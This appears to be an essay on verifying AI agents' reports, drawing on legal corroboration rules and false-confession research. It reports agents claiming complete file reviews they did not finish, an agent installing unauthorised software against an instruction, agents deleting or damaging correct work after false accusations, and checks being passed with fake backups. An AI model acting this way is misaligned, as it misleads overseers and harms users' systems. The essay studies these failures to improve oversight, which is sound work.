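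The overseer can do better with a check that the agent cannot predict or cannot pass with little effort. If a company always looks for a backup file of plausible size, an agent could pass with a large file of zeros. If the company instead restores the copy and looks up ten customers picked at random after the run, the easiest way to pass is to make a real backup. The company can announce this kind of check in advance without weakening it much, and doing so gives the agent a reason to do the work.

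### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using one language model to check another is cheap, so the value of r for pairs of models matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

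A model used as a judge will mark a mistake as correct if it shares the mistaken belief behind it, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves in this way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after accounting for their accuracy.

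*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel with correlated errors is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, although many of the items are ambiguous and could have made all the judges err together.

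More capable models still tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the earlier example, a second check with that correlation would multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Choosing a model from a different company barely helped. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

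Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to the six leading models doubled the panel's number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A checker needs to be accurate and to make different errors from the agent it checks, and such a model is hard to find. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write, looking for a better guide to shared errors than company names. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

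Studies disagree about whether a panel of models is more accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority answer was not always the right one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt.

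Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even weaker corroboration. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

All these experiments used exam questions, labels or comparisons of responses. A model that checks an agent's report against its tool-use log can see the relevant evidence, so its errors may be fewer and less correlated with another checker's. But a misleading log line may also mislead every model that reads it. A company can measure this for its own checkers. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from about 100 trusted examples. For agents' reports, these would be past claims whose truth the company has established,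 including enough false ones to count how many both checkers accepted.

A low correlation in such a sample would not rule out the strategic case. Hossain and colleagues studied a panel of ten judges, some of which favored answers in a particular position. They changed the answer key for some pairs of responses to simulate errors that matched this bias. With 20% of the pairs changed, the correlation between the judges' votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel seemed to be worth 6 independent judges instead of 3.4. But verdicts that at least three-quarters of the judges supported were right only 79% of the time, down from 90% with 5% of the pairs changed. An agent that learned to exploit one weakness in its checkers could get more false claims past them while making them look more independent.

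## How corroboration rules went wrong in the courts

When investigators and lawyers can't find the second source that a corroboration rule requires, some look harder for one, as the rule intends. Others have tortured suspects, dropped sound cases or argued for years about what "corroboration" means. A company that requires corroboration of an agent's final report should expect its engineers and agents to adapt to the rule too.

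### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Medieval European courts used ordeals to settle serious accusations, on the theory that God would reveal the truth. The Church effectively ended the practice in 1215, and Italian jurists designed a replacement from Roman and Church law. Langbein's *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978) explains that they wanted human verdicts to be as certain as divine ones, so they tried to remove the judge's discretion. For a crime that carried death or maiming, a court could convict only if two unimpeachable eyewitnesses had seen the act or the accused confessed. Circumstantial evidence was never enough, because a judge has to decide what to infer from it. Even if a suspect ran from a murdered man's house carrying the bloody dagger and the stolen goods, the court couldn't convict him on that evidence.

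Few murderers kill in front of two witnesses, so courts needed confessions, and from the thirteenth century they used torture to get them. The law allowed torture only when there was a "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. In Langbein's example, a dagger and stolen goods each counted as a quarter proof, so together they were enough to allow torture. A confession made under torture had no effect until the accused repeated it, free from torture, a day or so later. If he withdrew it, the court could torture him again.

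The jurists knew that pain could make innocent people confess, so they required the accused to supply details that, in the words of a German statute of 1532, "no innocent person can know". The examiner was not allowed to suggest the answers, and he had to verify them as far as he could. If the accused said he had buried the dagger under an old oak tree, the examiner had to send someone to dig there.

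This check failed for several reasons. An examiner could give away a detail by accident, and the slip was not always detectable afterwards. An innocent suspect might already know something about the crime, which would make his false confession convincing. Some courts enforced the duty to verify half-heartedly or not at all. Critics pointed out these faults as early as the Middle Ages, but judicial torture lasted until the mid-eighteenth century. Langbein attributes its survival to the two-witness rule, which left courts no tolerable alternative when an unrepentant criminal had acted in secret.

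Damaška, in *Evaluation of Evidence*, defends the system against part of this account. The rules could force a judge to spare someone he thought guilty, but never to convict someone he thought innocent, because he first had to decide whether the witnesses were unimpeachable and the confession true. Instead of resorting to torture in such cases, courts could impose a milder punishment on weaker evidence, or restrict a suspect's freedom without convicting or fully acquitting him and reopen the case if full proof turned up. Damaška argues that well-chosen rules that can only forbid a conviction, not require one, would still be useful today. This is a good argument for a minimum standard, but not for one that courts could seldom meet without a confession.

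Langbein sees the same pattern in American plea bargaining, in which prosecutors offer lighter punishment to defendants who admit guilt. In the 1730s, London's main criminal court held 12 to 20 felony jury trials a day. By 1968, the average felony jury trial in Los Angeles took 7.2 days. As safeguards made trials slower, prosecutors came to rely on pleas, which accounted for as many as 99% of felony convictions in some places. After a plea, the court convicts on the defendant's admission without testing the evidence at trial.

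A company could repeat the mistake by refusing to close an incident without either two independent records or an admission from the agent. When records were missing, engineers would question the agent until it admitted fault. If the developer also rewarded such admissions in training, the model would learn to make them when questioned, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

### Complainants in sexual cases, and children

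Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that rape was an accusation "easily to be made and hard to be proved", but he left it to the jury to decide how far to believe the accuser. *The Legacy of the Prompt Complaint Requirement, Corroboration Requirement, and Cautionary Instructions* (Anderson, 2004) traces how later courts turned his remarks into a standard warning. In twentieth-century England, judges had to tell juries that it was dangerous to convict someone of a sexual offence on the accuser's word alone, although they could do so if they were sure. Judges gave a similar warning about children who testified under oath, and the law required corroboration for younger children who testified without one.

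Some American states went further. In 1886, New York became the first to forbid a rape conviction on the complainant's unsupported testimony, and its courts made the rule stricter in the 1960s. Anderson cites decisions holding that a resulting pregnancy was not enough corroboration, that prosecutors had to corroborate penetration specifically, and that a defendant's confession did not satisfy the requirement.

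The evidence these rules required often doesn't exist. Corroboration in a rape case usually meant injuries, torn clothing or other signs of a struggle. In a US Justice Department study that Anderson cites, 68% of rape victims admitted to emergency rooms had no injuries outside the genital area, and victims admitted to emergency rooms were probably hurt more seriously than most. Suppose a complaint has an 80% chance of being true, and that false complainants never have such injuries. Finding no injuries then lowers the probability only to 73%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.68. Under New York's rule, the lack of injuries prevented a conviction if there was no other corroboration.

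The rules were also poor protection against a careful liar. Anderson's example is Potiphar's wife in Genesis, who accused Joseph of assaulting her after he refused her advances. She raised the alarm at once and showed the household his garment, which he had left behind while running away from her.

It is hard to establish how many prosecutions the rules prevented. In On the Issues' *Rape and Child Sex Abuse*, a New York prosecutor whose office campaigned for repeal wrote that the rule for child victims had "greatly hindered" cases against abusers. The figures on what happened after repeal are better, and they show less change than reformers expected. *Rape Law Reform and Instrumental Change in Six Urban Jurisdictions* (Horney and Spohn, 1991) analysed more than 20,000 cases from before and after states rewrote their rape laws in the 1970s. Only Detroit showed any of the predicted changes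 in how courts handled cases. Reports and the proportion that led to an indictment both rose there, but the conviction ratio did not. Michigan had changed several rape laws at once, so the increase can't be attributed to the change in corroboration rules alone.

Judges and lawyers in the six cities explained why ending the requirement had made so little difference. Courts had already relaxed it until, as one judge put it, "a scintilla of corroboration was satisfying". After repeal, prosecutors remained reluctant to bring uncorroborated cases because they expected jurors to want support for the complainant's account. Lin, DeStefano and Tyre (1990) reported in *Rape Cases Tough to Prosecute* that 36.9% of first-degree rape cases in New York City ended in conviction in 1988, fourteen years after New York repealed its rule for rape, compared with 60–70% of most felony arrests. Neither these figures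 nor Horney and Spohn's show that the New York rule was harmless, because Horney and Spohn did not study the city and there is no earlier conviction rate to compare with the 1988 one.

New York ended the corroboration requirement for child victims in 1984. The UK Parliament abolished the requirement for children in England in 1988, along with the automatic warning about their evidence, and abolished the warning about sexual complainants in 1994. Some defence lawyers then argued that judges should keep giving that warning at their discretion. In *R v Makanjuola* (1995), England's Court of Appeal refused to bring back the old practice this way. Lord Taylor held that a judge needs some evidence that the particular witness may be unreliable before giving a warning, and that being a sexual complainant or an accomplice is not such evidence.

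Defenders of the rules had serious arguments. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a draft statute for American states, admitted that its corroboration rule favoured the defendant, but justified this on the grounds that a false accusation is hard to disprove when the only evidence is one person's word against another's. *§ 33.07 Proving Rape at Trial*, part of a criminal-law treatise, adds that the requirement reduced the risk of racist convictions in the United States. A white woman suspected of a relationship with a Black man was under strong social pressure to say he had raped her.

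Anderson replies that Hale was writing before defendants had the presumption of innocence or the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which now protect people accused of any crime. Those protections failed to save many Black defendants from racist juries, so the treatise's argument still has force. But that argument justifies examining the pressure on a particular accuser, as *Makanjuola* allows, rather than distrusting all complainants. Similarly, a young child may adopt a suggestion from an adult's leading question. A second child's account does not guard against this if the same adult questioned both children, so a recording of the interviews is more useful.

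When Harvard College announced in 2002 that it would ordinarily not consider a student's complaint without independent corroboration, Anderson predicted that fewer students would complain. A company that ignored every warning its agents couldn't document would miss true ones. If it also penalized agents for sending such warnings, later versions might stop mentioning problems they couldn't prove.

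### Appeals about definitions

Once the law gives corroboration a technical definition, a lawyer can appeal on the ground that the judge explained it wrongly. English and Canadian judges had to give juries the *Baskerville* definition and point out which evidence could meet it, and a mistake could get a conviction overturned even when the evidence was strong. In a passage that *Forte v. United States* (1937) quotes, Wigmore complained that unscrupulous lawyers used the similar American rules on confessions as "mere verbal formulas with which to entrap the trial judge". He also thought that false confessions were exceedingly rare, which later research has made hard to believe, but his complaint about appeals doesn't depend on that.

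New York's older law required corroboration for rape but not for attempted rape, so prosecutors with no corroboration could charge an attempt. Appeal courts reversed such convictions if the complainant had described a completed rape. Uncorroborated testimony could therefore convict a man who had attempted rape but not one who had completed it. In *People v. Colon*, Justice Christ (1971) had to consider whether a newer penal code had changed this. To deal with the inconsistency, the code had extended the corroboration requirement to more sexual offences. The New York City Family Court mocked this reasoning in *In re Sam F* (1971), saying that the state, "having wrongly required corroboration for rape", had spread the flaw to other crimes for the sake of consistency.

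Canada's Supreme Court tried a different remedy in *Vetrovec v. The Queen* (1982), a heroin conspiracy case that depended partly on an accomplice's testimony. Justice Dickson thought the law had become needlessly technical and no longer served its purpose of finding out whether the witness was telling the truth. Evidence can restore a jury's faith in a witness even if it doesn't implicate the accused, and some accomplices are more trustworthy than others. The court abolished the automatic warning about accomplices and left trial judges to decide whether a witness's credibility called for a "clear and sharp warning" about relying on that testimony without other support.

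Unlike a discretionary warning, a fixed formula protects the defendant from a judge who fails to see the danger, and an appeal court can tell whether the judge followed it. Canadian lawyers went on appealing after *Vetrovec*, but now they argued about whether the judge should have given a warning and how strong it should have been. In *R v Khela* (2009), the Supreme Court set out what a proper warning should contain and said that the supporting evidence should be independent and material. American courts had similar trouble when they replaced the corpus delicti rule. Bender found that federal courts had struggled to apply the trustworthiness rule consistently, and Thumma and Brodman suggest a new Supreme Court decision or an amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence to settle what it requires.

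A rule that every claim by an agent needs "two independent log entries" would invite the same disputes. If an agent reported making a backup, engineers might debate whether a repeated command counts as a second entry instead of restoring the backup to see whether it works. An agent could also learn to satisfy the rule by running every command twice.

### Crimes that leave no trace

Bender cites a 1996 Washington case in which, as in *LaRosa*, the corpus delicti rule blocked a confession because the alleged crime had left no trace. The court overturned the conviction of a man who had confessed to sexually abusing his three-year-old daughter. Critics object that the rule can reward offenders who choose victims unable to testify and take care to leave no evidence.

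The rule failed to protect people who confess to someone else's crime. New Jersey's Supreme Court saw "little difference in kind" between convicting such a person and convicting someone of a crime that never happened. Bender concluded that the rule had been badly designed from the beginning.

Defenders can point to people the rule would have saved. In 1660, an Englishman named William Harrison disappeared, and his servant John Perry told magistrates that Perry's own mother and brother had killed Harrison. All three Perrys were hanged, but Harrison came home in 1662. A court that had insisted on proof of his death would not have convicted them.

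Opponents also say that newer safeguards against coerced confessions have made the rule out of date. But those safeguards wouldn't have helped LaRosa if his confession was false, because he called the police dispatcher voluntarily. Colorado's rule was also not very demanding, since prosecutors needed only "slight" evidence that the crime had occurred. They had told the trial judge that they would present medical evidence and the daughter's statements to a social worker, but they presented neither. The visitor logs showed only that he had an opportunity, and the court of appeals noted that a parent with custody has one almost all the time. His acquittal therefore doesn't prove that the rule freed a guilty man.

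Some actions an agent might admit to leave equally little trace. If it reports that it opened a confidential salary file, an end-state check will show the file unchanged, and a company that required visible damage as corroboration would dismiss the admission.

### Scotland's dispute over its general rule

Scotland has come close to abolishing its requirement of two sources for each crucial fact. In *Cadder v HM Advocate* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on what suspects had told police without access to a lawyer. The Scottish government then asked a judge, Lord Carloway, to review criminal procedure. His 2011 report, the Carloway Review, recommended ending the general requirement for corroboration. He thought that courts should assess the quality of evidence rather than count its sources, and that the rule kept sound cases out of court, particularly those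 about crimes committed in private.

Most other Scottish judges opposed the change. Their leader, Lord Gill, warned against it in 2013, and opponents feared miscarriages of justice. Some also doubted that abolition would raise the conviction rate, since juries could acquit in the weak cases that the old rule would have kept from reaching them. Scotland also let eight of fifteen jurors convict, so corroboration protected defendants from a verdict that almost half the jury rejected. A second review, by Lord Bonomy, favoured keeping the requirement for confessions and hearsay. The government dropped its plan in 2015.

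The judges' views later shifted. By 2022, two-thirds of those who responded to a consultation wanted to abolish the rules because they had become complex and caused problems in cases of rape and domestic abuse. The others still saw corroboration as an important protection.

The High Court then relaxed the rule itself. In October 2023, seven judges, with Carloway presiding, held that a complainer's distress after an alleged rape could corroborate her account that she had not consented. Carloway said that an overly technical approach increased the risk of a miscarriage of justice. In 2024, nine judges went further and held that what a complainer says soon after the event can corroborate even her account of who attacked her. They overruled a 1938 decision that, because such statements came from the complainer herself, had treated them only as a sign that her story was consistent. A case that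 depends on one accuser can now meet the corroboration requirement if she spoke to somebody soon afterwards.

The argument that a spontaneous reaction is itself evidence is stronger for distress than for words, particularly words that identify the attacker. A friend who finds a woman shaking and in tears has seen her distress directly, but knows the attacker's name only because she gave it.

In 2025, the Scottish Parliament raised the majority needed for a guilty verdict to two-thirds of the jury and abolished "not proven", a second form of acquittal. It kept the corroboration requirement, although the larger majority weakens one of the arguments for it.

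A company whose rule rejects too many true reports may be tempted to do what the Scottish court did and keep the rule while accepting more kinds of evidence as a second source. For instance, it could count the agent's progress message "backup complete" as support for the same claim in its final report. The company would do better to exempt low-risk claims openly and label them uncorroborated, so that anyone who later relies on the backup knows nobody has checked it.

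## False confessions that matched the facts

Medieval examiners tested a confession by asking for details that only the guilty person could know. Police today look for the same kind of detail, and courts that apply the trustworthiness rule treat it as a reason to believe the confession. But DNA tests have cleared dozens of Americans whose false confessions contained such details, and the police had probably supplied most of those details. Researchers call it contamination when facts pass from the questioner or the case file into a statement, which then appears to confirm them. An engineer who pastes an error message into a conversation and asks an agent what it did wrong can contaminate the answer in the same way.

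### What innocent suspects seemed to know

*The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) examines the cases of 40 people who confessed to rapes or murders and were later cleared by DNA tests. In 36 of the 38 cases for which Garrett obtained trial or pretrial records, police reported that the suspect had given specific details of the crime. In 27 cases, detectives stressed that the details were secret or that other evidence confirmed them. Officers in 27 cases also denied under oath that they had disclosed the facts to the suspect.

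Some of the records show a questioner supplying a detail to the suspect. Calvin Ollins and Marcellius Bradford, both fourteen, confessed to killing a medical student in Chicago. Ollins signed a statement saying that his cousin had hit her with a piece of concrete, which matched an object police had found at the scene. Two hours later, Bradford said the weapon was a brick. The prosecutor taking his statement asked, "Was this brick a piece of concrete from the ground?" Bradford agreed, and "concrete" replaced "brick" throughout the typed text. At the cousin's trial, he said "brick" again, and a lawyer corrected him. The prosecution then told the jury that his account fitted the evidence.

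Garrett draws no conclusion about whether officers lied. Many probably believed the suspect was guilty and didn't notice that they had revealed details of the crime. James Trainum, a detective, has described showing a suspect the evidence against her to demonstrate the strength of his case. She later repeated the details to him, and he discovered the mistake only because his team had filmed the interrogation, which it didn't usually do.

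*Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) added 26 more false confessions, making 66 in all. These too seemed to contain inside information, and in nearly half of the new cases the court convicted the defendant even though a DNA test had already excluded him. Police had apparently recorded only one of the 66 interrogations in full. The suspect in that case, Johnny Williams, could say only "I guess I did it" about the crime. His case fits the theory that the details came from the questioning, but it is only one case.

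### The Deskovic case

Jeffrey Deskovic was a classmate of a fifteen-year-old girl who was raped and murdered in New York State. He attended her wake and was eager to help solve the crime. Police questioned him for hours over several sessions. They had a tape recorder at one session but turned it on and off, recording only 35 minutes.

According to police, Deskovic drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that they had never made public. He said the victim had suffered a blow to the temple and that he had held his hand over her mouth, perhaps for too long. In his last statement, which ended with him curled up on the floor crying, he reportedly said he had hit her with a Gatorade bottle that was on the path. Police testified that they searched the area the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap.

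The FBI's DNA tests excluded Deskovic before the trial. The district attorney relied on the confession and suggested that the victim might have had sex with someone else shortly before her death, though nobody had investigated this. He told the jury that detectives had kept their findings secret so that no suspect could later claim police had told him the facts. Deskovic was seventeen when the jury convicted him, and he spent more than fifteen years in prison. In 2006, a new DNA test matched a man already convicted of another murder, who then confessed and pleaded guilty.

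A later inquiry by the district attorney's office found two possible explanations for what Deskovic knew. Either police had told him, deliberately or by accident, or their questioning at his school and elsewhere had spread the secrets through the community. Garrett thinks it far more likely that police told him.

The bottle cap is the most troubling detail because it looked like the best kind of support. The leading American police manual, by Fred Inbau and John Reid, gives special weight to evidence the interrogators did not yet know about, such as a weapon they later find where the suspect said he hid it. If police had already known about the bottle and mentioned it to Deskovic, finding the cap the next day would not have corroborated his confession. To rule this out, a court needs a record of what the questioners knew and said before the suspect spoke, which the 35 minutes of tape could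 not provide.

### Evidence gathered after a confession

A confession can also distort the evidence that investigators collect afterwards. In *Confessions That Corrupt*, the psychologist Saul Kassin and his colleagues looked for this effect in the case files of the Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to free wrongly convicted people. They compared cases involving false confessions with cases involving mistaken eyewitnesses to see what other evidence was wrong and which error came first.

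The false-confession cases were significantly more likely to contain several errors. Invalid or improper forensic science accompanied false confessions most often, followed by mistaken eyewitnesses and then informants. When a case contained several errors, the confession had usually come first.

This order suggests that confessions influenced the later evidence, but doesn't prove that they did. Police under pressure to solve a murder might both push a suspect too hard and accept poor laboratory work. The sample also omits cases in which sound forensic evidence exposed a false confession before trial, so it probably exaggerates how often the two kinds of error occur together. Experiments do provide some evidence of influence. The news site The Intercept describes studies in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to match partial prints after hearing irrelevant information, such as that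 the suspect had confessed.

When a confession influences a fingerprint examiner's judgment, the resulting match is not independent evidence that the confession is true. An engineer could be influenced in the same way by an agent's admission that its script deleted some records. When the engineer then checks the log for the deletion, an ambiguous entry may look like confirmation. It would be better for a colleague who hasn't read the admission to examine the log.

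### What exoneration cases cannot show

None of these studies shows how common false confessions are. About 29% of people cleared by DNA had confessed falsely, according to The Intercept, but that figure is a share of wrongful convictions, not of confessions. Garrett's cases are also unusual among false confessions. Most involve rape by a stranger, because that crime tends to leave biological evidence and the attacker's identity tends to be in doubt. In 26 of his first 40 cases, the suspect was under eighteen, mentally disabled or both.

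The figure of 36 out of 38 probably overstates how often false confessions contain convincing details. Every confession in the sample led to a conviction, and a case built on a vague confession is more likely to collapse before trial. To calculate a likelihood ratio for such details, we would also need to know how often true confessions contain them. Garrett could not use true confessions as a comparison group for contamination, because a guilty person can know the details without being told. His cases still show that an innocent person's confession can contain many accurate, secret details and persuade a jury.

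DNA exoneration cases also leave out confessions to crimes that never happened, since a DNA exoneration requires evidence from a real crime. When an AI model makes a false admission, it may well be admitting to something that never happened.

### ChatGPT's confession to hacking

In 2026, Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, persuaded ChatGPT to accept that it had hacked his email and sent text messages to his contacts, neither of which it could have done. The Intercept reports that he borrowed his methods from the Reid technique, a confrontational style of interrogation common in American police departments.

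ChatGPT denied the accusation, even after Heaton told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done. He then invented evidence, as American police may legally do. He claimed that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him that a flaw in the code had let ChatGPT into his email. ChatGPT replied that the accusation was impossible but that it could not disprove his claims. Heaton then offered to draft a confession and revised the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final text said that OpenAI's investigation had attributed the messages to a system associated with the session, and continued, "I accept this conclusion."

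This one informal demonstration can't show how often the method works, or whether the invented investigation mattered more than Heaton's persistence, because he was trying to get a confession and stopped when he had one. The statement is also weaker than "I hacked your email," because it only accepts somebody else's finding. That would be fairly reasonable if OpenAI really had investigated, since a chatbot usually can't inspect the company's systems. Kassin asked who could resist such methods if ChatGPT, which feels no stress or fatigue, could not. The inference is doubtful because a model can have other weaknesses, such as a tendency to agree with its user.

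The exercise is most useful as an example of contamination. Heaton supplied the crime, the flaw and the investigation. An investigator who read only the final statement might think ChatGPT had confirmed OpenAI's findings.

### Controlled tests of false accusations

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when someone wrongly finds fault with their work. They built 365 tasks and ran 14 models in Claude Code. Each scored run began with work that was verifiably correct. The agent then received a false accusation that it could not check, because the facts that would settle it were in a system the agent could not access. The files it could see supported the existing work, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

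Claude Sonnet 5 at least partly accepted the accusation in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6-Sol in 41% and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. Another model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on 85% of those the experts audited. Having just done the work did little to protect the agents. On average, they used the available evidence less well when they had finished and verified the work in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved records.

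Many agents also acted on the accusation. In one task, a manager blamed a certificate setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed but deleted the setting anyway, which cut off the site's encrypted connections. Across all tasks, the share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. When the accusation appeared in the project's background files rather than coming from a person in the conversation, agents accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs.

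These rates limit how strongly an admission can support an accusation. Suppose an agent admits every real fault an engineer accuses it of. If it also admits 41% of the faults it did not commit, an admission has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and raises the probability that the accusation is true from 50% to 71%. With Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5%, the ratio would be about 28 and the probability would rise from 50% to 97%. Both results are upper limits because they assume that the agent admits every real fault. Mao and colleagues made only false accusations, so they did not measure how often the models admit real ones. The false-admission rates could also be lower where an agent can check the accusation.

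In another test with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, the researchers told the agents to require new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace before undoing verified work. The severity of false confessions fell by about 57%, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. But such a rule could stop an agent from correcting a real fault if the evidence was in a partner's system.

Models can also be unreliable when reporting their own traits. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that researchers have often used in lie-detection experiments, has only a limited capacity for introspection. Such a model's admission to a hidden behaviour is weak evidence that it has one.

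An AI agent can apologize without admitting an error. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, 58.7% of replies with an apology still maintained the original claim. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% to 42.4% as the challenge grew stronger. An overseer should therefore check what, if anything, the agent concedes, rather than how apologetic it sounds.

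A fluent explanation also doesn't show that a model has observed the cause of its mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models judged which text a teenager had written, then were told the answer and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 criticised itself the most, often for stereotyping, and its judgements also followed the stereotype most closely. Its diagnosis may well have been right, but the researchers think such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of the model's reasoning.

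### Questioning an agent after an incident

Both the exoneration cases and the experiments suggest that a matching detail counts as corroboration only if the speaker could not have got it from the questioner, the prompt or the file. Suppose customers' addresses are missing the morning after a database migration. An engineer pastes in a 02:14 error message about a nonexistent table, "customer_addresses", and asks the agent why it deleted the table. The agent replies, "I deleted customer_addresses at 02:14 because I mistook it for a leftover from the old structure."

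The reply adds nothing to what the engineer already had. The table's name and the time come from the error message, the deletion comes from the question, and the reason would sound plausible after almost any migration. The time in particular seems copied, because 02:14 is when a program failed to find the table, not necessarily when the table disappeared.

A question can give away a fact without stating it. Douglas Warney, one of the innocent men in Garrett's study, first said he had stabbed the victim once. The sergeant, who knew there were many wounds, asked again how many times, and Warney raised the number to as many as fifteen. Asking an agent "Are you sure that's all you deleted?" could likewise prompt it to report more deletions.

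Inbau and Reid warn that once police tell a suspect how the crime happened, they can never properly test his knowledge again. An engineer often can retest an agent by restoring a copy of the conversation from before the error message and asking an open question, such as "What did you change in the database?" If the agent still reports deleting the table, that report did not come from the error message. The engineer should ask in several fresh copies, since a model's answers vary. The copies will still be contaminated if the agent saw the error during its own run or can read the incident ticket.

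In another copy, the engineer could ask why the agent deleted a table that is still intact. Two of the men in Garrett's study, Earl Washington and Jerry Townsend, readily confessed to every crime police asked them about. If the agent also admits to the invented deletion, its first admission is weak evidence. If it denies the invented deletion, the first admission is somewhat more credible but still needs support.

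Even an uncontaminated answer may only repeat the agent's own log. A guilty suspect remembers the crime separately from the police file, but an agent generally knows about its run from the transcript in its context window or from notes it saved. If it quotes the exact command that deleted the table, it may just be reading the log, which the engineer can also read. A summary of a long conversation can make this worse if it records that "the migration deleted customer_addresses" but not who first claimed it. Ada JoAnn Taylor, who falsely confessed to a murder in Nebraska, similarly testified that she could hardly separate her memories from the suggestions of police, who had shown her a video of the crime scene and other defendants' statements. Models can also fail to notice when someone has inserted text into their responses. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues,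 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected only 9–35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences, though stronger prompting raised the rate.

The agent's answer is more useful when it leads to new evidence. Suppose the agent says it first copied the addresses to a table called "addr_tmp_7", which nobody had mentioned, and the engineer finds the missing rows there. This resembles finding a weapon where a suspect said he hid it, except that a suspect in a cell can't plant the weapon, while an agent with database access could find or create a suitable table before it answers. The engineer should therefore remove the agent's access before asking and check when the table was created.

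Why an agent acted is harder to verify than what it did. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent at a university lab that installed 107 unauthorised software components, despite an earlier instruction not to install the tool involved. When the lead researcher stopped it, the agent said that it had mistaken the word "continue" for permission. In a later structured interview, it gave a different account, which fitted the researchers' theory that a general instruction to be resourceful had outweighed the specific ban. Both factors may have contributed. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed the events from logs, command history and messages, and treated the interview only as the agent's own account.

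Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that after the loss of a year of lecture notes, the agent told the professor, "You're right to be angry", and blamed its own "carelessness". Missing files and a log of the command could establish that the agent deleted the notes, but not that it was careless. If an overseer accepts that explanation and stops investigating, an undetected misleading instruction or faulty tool could cause the same loss again.

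## Controlled tests of what agents say they did

Some agents admit to faults they don't have when falsely accused. A company is more likely to worry about the opposite error, an agent reporting work it never did. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a record of the run that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Some researchers give an agent a task it could finish and look for parts it skipped. Others break a tool or remove a file that the task requires, so any report of full success must be false.

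### File reviews that agents could have finished

The earlier probability calculation used counts from OverclaimBench, in which Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios were a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a release check on payments software (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519). Each collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model, so lack of space doesn't explain why those models skipped files. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to say how it had scoped its review.

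Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

A program then searched the tool results for lines that appeared in only one file of the collection. If a single such line reached the agent or one of its subagents, the whole file counted as touched. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, compared the report from each incomplete run with the list of untouched files. Agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these reports, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

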